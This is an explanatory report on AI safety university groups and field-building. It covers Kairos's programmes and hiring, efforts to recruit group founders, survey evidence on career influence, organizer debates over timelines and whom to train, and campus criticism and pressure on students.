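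**New organizations.** An incubator called Kairos Labs is due to start in early 2027, mainly for projects other than technical research. Kairos saw the need for an incubator while running the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for generalists in Berkeley that it started with Constellation in 2026. A separate team will take on smaller, time-sensitive projects as opportunities arise.

Some commenters on the announcement warned against growing too quickly and trying too many new things at once. The second worry is reasonable because, while Kairos can count how many organizers it supports, it will be harder to tell whether an incubator or a shared database is working, and the same small leadership has to judge all of them. Kairos describes the new projects as bets and says it will change course if they fail.

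### A team that is still forming

Kairos grew from three staff in January 2026 to 12 by early September, and hoped to have 18 by the end of the year. It was advertising ten jobs in September, so it can't have expected to fill them all by year's end. Pay had also risen. In spring 2025 the third employee was to earn between $80,000 and $130,000. The senior jobs advertised in September 2026 started at $140,000 and went up to $270,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area.

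The head of groups will matter most to student organizers. They will report to Topaz, decide which groups and organizers Kairos funds, choose which of the new ideas to try, and hire the rest of the team. Kairos wanted someone with direct experience of university groups, and shortlisted candidates had to complete a paid three-day trial. Applications closed on September 25, and the new head was to start by early November if possible. It is unclear who, if anyone, has taken the job.

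### Finding founders

Pathfinder can only help students who have already decided to start or run a group, and at many universities nobody has. In July 2026 two former student founders, with funding from Kairos, set out to find potential founders. Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, counted groups at only 37 of the top 100 universities in the United States. Duke, the University of Pennsylvania, New York University and Johns Hopkins were among those without one.

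Jason Chin and Thomas Rodskog think that many of these universities have a student who could run a group but has never considered it, or who is put off by the work. A founder usually starts alone, and has to speak in public and become known on campus as the AI safety person. The students best suited to that are often busy with something else. Until now, a group has typically needed a student who had learned about AI safety without a local group, knew that help existed, and was willing to do this work.

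Their AI Safety Seeding Initiative looks for possible founders on LinkedIn, Reddit and Discord and asks people in the field to recommend others. It also asks students with no interest in AI safety to suggest classmates. Each candidate has a 20-minute call about their motives, their knowledge of the field and how much time they have. The team helps those who seem suitable to find co-organizers, build a website, plan the first term and apply to Pathfinder. In the most promising cases, Chin, Rodskog or volunteers from other groups may do some of the organizing during the first term.

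Few people had tried this deliberately before. Chin and Rodskog give the example of Caltech, where Tzu Kit Chan helped set up a group. Chan, who has started or mentored more than 50 groups, now advises the initiative, as does Jeremy Kintana of Kairos. A group started by an outsider still has to find its own leaders once the first founder graduates, and the initiative is too new to show how often that happens. The initiative aimed to have its first groups running by autumn 2026, but it is unclear how many there are. It began with American universities, but Chin said in July that it was likely to expand abroad.

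## What the groups have achieved, and what is disputed

Chin and Rodskog want more universities to have a group, partly because of a 2023 survey. Their AI Safety Seeding Initiative cites it as showing that university groups were "the single most common career influence" among people working on catastrophic risks.

Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team, which funds field-building, ran the survey. It asked people who worked on such risks, or seemed likely to, which four things had most influenced their careers, without offering a list of answers. Some respondents worked at AI companies or at research, policy and field-building organizations, and others were early in their careers. Asya Bergal, a member of the team, reports in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that 82 of the 329 respondents (25%) named a university group. The careers advice organization 80,000 Hours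 came second with 66, and effective altruism conferences third with 38.

The ranking depends on how the team grouped the answers. The team counted all university groups as one influence but counted each writer separately. Six writers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, got 101 mentions in total. Some respondents probably named more than one of them, but books and blogs might still have come first if the team had also counted them as one influence.

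Most of the 82 were probably thinking of effective altruism groups. The survey mainly captured effects from 2020 to 2022, and the Harvard AI safety group started only in spring 2022. Bergal also thinks many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023 than do now. The survey is therefore decent evidence that student groups can change people's careers, but it provides little evidence about AI safety groups in particular.

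Bergal acknowledges problems with the sample. The team found some respondents through field-building organizations, which would tend to know people from their own programmes, and respondents knew that a funder of such programmes was asking. A bigger problem is that the survey left out everyone who joined a group and then did something else, so it can't show what share of members went on to work in the field. Figures from Georgia Tech's AI safety group show how much this omission can matter. In 2025 the group estimated that over 90% of its organizers and engaged members had taken the intro fellowship, but that fewer than 20% of those who took it became engaged members.

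The number of people working full time on risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025, according to *Building the field of AI safety*. In *AI safety fieldbuilding*, 80,000 Hours attributes part of this growth to surging interest in language models, but judges that the field would have grown much less without field-building. This is hardly an independent assessment, since it relies partly on the same survey and 80,000 Hours gets money from the same funder.

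Personal accounts give a better idea of what a group can do. Adam Kaufman joined the Harvard group's reading course and made most of his close friends there. At a retreat he met Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, where Kaufman now works. He told Bergal that without the club he would probably have been "more depressed and confused" about what he should do. Gabriel Wu, the group's former director, now works on alignment at OpenAI. He said that older students kept pushing him to apply for things and made sure he didn't get lost.

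Bergal picked these accounts to illustrate successes. Both men were also interested before the group reached them. Kaufman had long thought superintelligence would be dangerous, and Wu had been given a book on existential risk as a first-year student. The group gave them friends, encouragement and introductions. A survey of attitudes before and after an intro fellowship would not measure most of these benefits.

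### What organizers agree on

In summer 2024, organizers at seven universities each wrote about two pages on what had and hadn't worked in their groups. Other organizers turned the main points into 21 claims, and about 15 people voted on them that August at the third OASIS workshop. These are some of the results. The half votes are presumably split votes.

| Claim | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising should mention catastrophic risks explicitly | 9 | 0.5 |
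| Groups should try to work with an AI ethics club if there is one | 8 | 0.5 |
| Participants should do the readings during the session | 9 | 2 |
| Intro fellowships should be selective, accepting under half of applicants, say | 9 | 2 |
| Most groups do too little to reach faculty | 8 | 3 |
| Research projects are a good next step after the intro fellowship | 7 | 5 |
| Groups shouldn't change the standard curriculum much | 6.5 | 6 |
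| Machine learning bootcamps demand too much of students to be worth running | 3.5 | 5 |
| Outreach should be as truthful as possible, even if it sounds doomy | 3.5 | 8 |
| Groups should select for talent over motivation | 3 | 9 |
| Even intro fellowships should include hands-on work such as coding | 2.5 | 7 |

The organizers all agreed that groups should hold social events every week or two and be selective about membership. In two votes on outreach, nearly all of them wanted to be open about catastrophic risk, but most didn't want to sound as pessimistic as full honesty might require.

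Organizers were more evenly divided on research. Groups that had tried running their own projects had mixed success at best. Some organizers thought that a group without skilled graduate students had no advantage in teaching research and should send its members to programmes like SPAR or MATS. Organizers also agreed that running a few programmes well was better than running many with too little support, which was one of the lessons from Harvard and MIT in 2022.

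The votes show what experienced organizers believed, but nobody checked the claims against what later happened to participants. Some of the advice also suits only popular groups, since a new group with 12 applicants can't reasonably turn half of them away.

### Counting jobs

By September 2026 Kairos had found about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after one of its programmes. An AI agent looked up what past participants were doing, and staff then checked each person by hand and kept only those at organizations they considered committed to AI safety. Kairos calls the count conservative. The count covers SPAR and other programmes as well as support for group organizers, so we can't tell from it how many of the 80 came out of university groups.

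Kairos believes its programmes were the main reason for a large fraction of these careers. It points out that it works with people at an early stage, that many of the 80 had not been in any other AI safety programme, and that it surveys participants before and after. These are reasonable grounds, but Kairos had no comparison group, and someone who has been in only one programme may still have learned a lot from friends or books. Kairos also doesn't give the total number of participants.

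Both omissions matter. Suppose 1,000 people had taken part and 2% of them would have found such a job anyway. Then 20 of the 80 would have entered the field without Kairos, and the programmes would have added 60. The table shows the number added under other assumptions. All the figures except the 80 are invented for illustration.

| Assumed participants | 1% would have entered anyway | 2% | 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
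| 500 | 75 | 70 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 60 | 40 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 40 | 0 |

The share of participants who would have entered the field anyway is probably much higher than among ordinary students, because they were keen enough to apply and Kairos thought them good enough to accept. But many joined recently and are still studying, so the count will miss careers they have not yet started.

Kairos could get a better answer with fairly little effort by running the same search on people who narrowly missed a place. There should be plenty of them, since SPAR expects to accept well over 500 people from its latest 6,000 applications. If the people who narrowly missed a place found jobs almost as often as participants did, the programme would be adding little.

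Kairos's results will get harder to measure as it branches out, which is part of the worry that it is taking on too much at once. Kairos plans to give its main programmes their own teams, which would help with the workload. It also hopes the Talent Commons database can eventually track the results of field-building programmes, which would help with measurement if the database also followed people the programmes rejected.

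### Whom to teach if time is short

In early 2025 a participant in the fourth OASIS workshop argued in *Advice for AI safety university group organizers* that field-building was "on a deadline". The author expected human safety researchers to be largely obsolete once AI can do nearly all remote work, so a student who needs five years of training might arrive too late. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster the author respected, had a median estimate of 2027 for AI reaching that point. The author recommended that groups concentrate on graduate students and skilled researchers who could make a real contribution within two or three years, and suggested that technically skilled students who would take longer could move toward governance, where there is less to learn first.

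Organizers doing valuable research were advised not to give it up for more organizing, because organizers themselves had often gone on to the most impactful careers to come out of the groups. The advice may be good, but the reason for it suggests that running a group does more for a student than attending one.

A commenter accepted the deadline but disagreed with the preference for graduate students. The commenter argued that people with little experience in AI safety had produced some of the field's best work, and that undergraduates often looked more promising over a two-year window.

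Georgia Tech's organizers took a similar view of the deadline later that year. They decided to spend less time training new undergraduates, who they expected would soon pick up the skills elsewhere, and more on assembling strong research teams. An organizer at the University of Chicago disagreed, arguing that SPAR had become so competitive that it would probably reject a talented first-year student with no research experience. Giving such students their first project was, in the organizer's view, one of the most useful things the Chicago group did, and might make them ready for a job about a year sooner.

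The whole path would still take three years or more, which the Chicago organizer conceded was too slow if transformative AI came within a couple of years. But groups can achieve much more if it is at least five years away, so planning for that case makes sense. The students most worried about short timelines tend to drop out anyway, as three did at Chicago. The organizer also said they considered short timelines much less likely than most other organizers did.

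The Georgia Tech group replied that more than 95% of the new undergraduates who wanted to do research with it already had some exposure to technical research. For these students, a first publication in AI safety would be worth more. Part of this disagreement comes from differences in who applies. A group adds little by offering a first project to applicants who already work in a professor's lab, but at another university that offer could be the only one a student gets.

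Kairos once considered redirecting much of its work away from people early in their careers, but it has become keener to support them because of its new estimate of five to nine months for its most promising participants. Bergal has also seen some university students do useful work within a year, and the AI Safety Seeding Initiative says it is "not uncommon" for top talent to go from vague interest to a full-time job in six to 12 months.

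All of these estimates describe the fastest students. They are good evidence that undergraduates aren't always too slow, but they don't support spending more time on the typical beginner. If anything, they support extending the selective approach in the 2025 advice to undergraduates.

A commenter on Bergal's post was more pessimistic and guessed that perhaps half of those who start in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at AI research. Others replied that newcomers can use the same systems to learn faster, and that much of the useful work is in policy and communication. If the first commenter is right, policy courses like AISST's may be a better use of a group's time than technical ones.

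### Money and campus opinion

In a July 2023 article on Open Philanthropy's influence on students, The Washington Post reported that the foundation had put nearly half a billion dollars into developing talent to fight rogue AI. The spending included money for think tanks, prizes and YouTube channels as well as student groups. Undergraduates who led groups could receive up to $80,000 a year, plus up to $100,000 for their group's expenses.

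Timnit Gebru, who formerly co-led Google's ethical AI team, said the conversation had been "hijacked". She and other critics thought the movement drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as racist mortgage algorithms and the use of artists' work without payment. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that algorithmic racism also deserved a robust response, and that it and the more speculative risks both came from AI systems not behaving as their programmers intended. The foundation had focused on the speculative risks partly because few others did, as it had with pandemics before the coronavirus.

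Paul Edwards, who helped teach a Stanford course on human extinction, was more concerned about how the movement checked its ideas. He said that authors revised their work in response to comments on shared online forums, with little involvement from academic experts. There is some evidence for this. When Gabriel Mukobi announced Stanford's AI safety group in 2022, he wrote that it would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". Judging by their vote on faculty outreach, organizers later came to regret this distance from academics, and CBAI tried to reduce it with a workshop for established academics in September 2026.

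The money clearly helped students who were worried about AI to organize, but it is harder to show that the money caused their worry. Mukobi found the idea of extinction hard to believe when he first heard it, and took it more seriously as AI improved during 2022. By then he had joined Stanford's effective altruism club, so it is hard to separate the movement's influence on him from the influence of the technology. The Post described the danger as "purely hypothetical", which is harder to defend since the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, though that was very far from extinction.

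By then, students were also organizing elsewhere on campus. Marx (2026), in *Questioning Dangerous Technologies at MIT*, reports on Radius, an MIT ethics programme with roots in protest during the Vietnam War. Its director remembers that at a symposium three years earlier, about a hundred students and researchers were enthusiastic about AI, and hardly anyone raised a hand when asked about concerns. At a Radius event in September 2026, a doctoral student asked who was scared about AI safety, and all of the roughly fifty students raised their hands. People who attend such an event are more likely to be worried, so the two responses aren't really comparable. Still, concern about AI at MIT is no longer confined to the groups that Coefficient Giving funds.

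### Whether safety training speeds up AI

Some people within the field worry that the groups train students who go on to make AI more powerful, which is known as capabilities work. A commenter on Bergal's post cited a study of alumni of MATS, the mentored research programme, in which about 78% were working on alignment or control, including independent researchers, and 1.4% on capabilities. Someone from MATS then gave a less favourable ratio from longer-term data, with eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities. Students in an intro fellowship have made a smaller commitment than MATS fellows, so their ratio could well be worse.

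People also disagree about how many capabilities researchers a programme could add for each safety researcher before it did more harm than good. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each group. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1, which looks like progress. The person from MATS thought one new safety researcher might make up for as many as a hundred new capabilities researchers.

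A commenter on Kairos's announcement questioned the assumption behind such calculations. In the commenter's hypothetical, AI companies need one safety researcher for every nine capabilities researchers to keep up their present speed. Capabilities jobs are easy to fill because they pay well, so safety researchers are the scarce ones, and training more of them would let the companies go faster. If a shortage of safety work is holding the companies back in this way, even a programme whose graduates all went into safety could speed up AI.

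An organizer who knows Kairos's programmes replied that Kairos screens for people who care about the outcome, encourages them to ask whether they should work at an AI company at all, and also supports policy work. The commenter wasn't satisfied and wanted a serious effort to persuade people to leave jobs where they were making things worse.

Others hold field-building partly responsible for the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Bergal replies that it should then also get credit for the whole movement concerned with catastrophic risks, without which the world would face the same dangers with less awareness of them. A few more recruits are also unlikely to speed up AI much, because so much money now goes into it. For student groups, the second point is stronger, because most of them began long after those companies did.

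### Students who leave, and one who stayed

Alice Blair enrolled at MIT in 2023 and later left because she feared she might not live to graduate. She became a technical writer at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* recounts her story, which Forbes reported in 2025. Nikola Jurković, formerly of the Harvard group, was sympathetic. He argued that if AI was going to automate people's careers by the end of the decade, each year at college was a year lost from a short career. The AI researcher Gary Marcus thought it extremely unlikely that human-level AI would arrive within five years and accused the industry of hype.

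It is unclear whether Blair had belonged to MAIA or whether anyone encouraged her to leave. But the field rewards such decisions, which partly explain Kairos's shorter estimate. A student who leaves for a job loses little and may be able to go back, but one who leaves without a job risks much more and may regret it for a long time if AI progress is slower than expected.

Critics also think that the field presses people to join regardless of their skills. One commenter on Bergal's post said they had met dozens of people experienced in other worthwhile work who seemed to be under this pressure. A reply said that Kairos words its decision emails to nudge some applicants toward other options, while trying not to discourage good people who have been rejected once.

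*Are we cooked?* (2026) is a Carnegie Mellon student's account of the pressure at a weekend workshop that MAIA and AISST held that spring. The student arrived believing that the world wouldn't end within five years and that people should stay at university and build solid foundations. In an early session, a speaker from Anthropic had the audience estimate the chance of AI killing more than a billion people under various scenarios. Speakers in several talks suggested that AI might automate all of the participants' research within two or three years.

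The student wanted to become an academic and had never expected much pushback. At the workshop, and again on the bus back, people asked whether an academic career would have enough impact. Only one of Saturday's many speakers was an academic, and he advised waiting to start a PhD until one had something one needed to teach others. The student also began to think that working at OpenAI might not be wrong for someone with good intentions. This kind of change worries people who fear the groups are helping the AI companies.

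For several days afterwards the student felt "alone", though more reflective than depressed, and learned that others felt the same after such workshops. A year earlier, *Advice for AI safety university group organizers* had recommended that leaders talk openly about the emotional effects and plan social events unrelated to AI.

The student came away taking short timelines more seriously, but still in favour of strict regulation and frustrated that the field was so hidden from everyone else. They still planned to go to graduate school.
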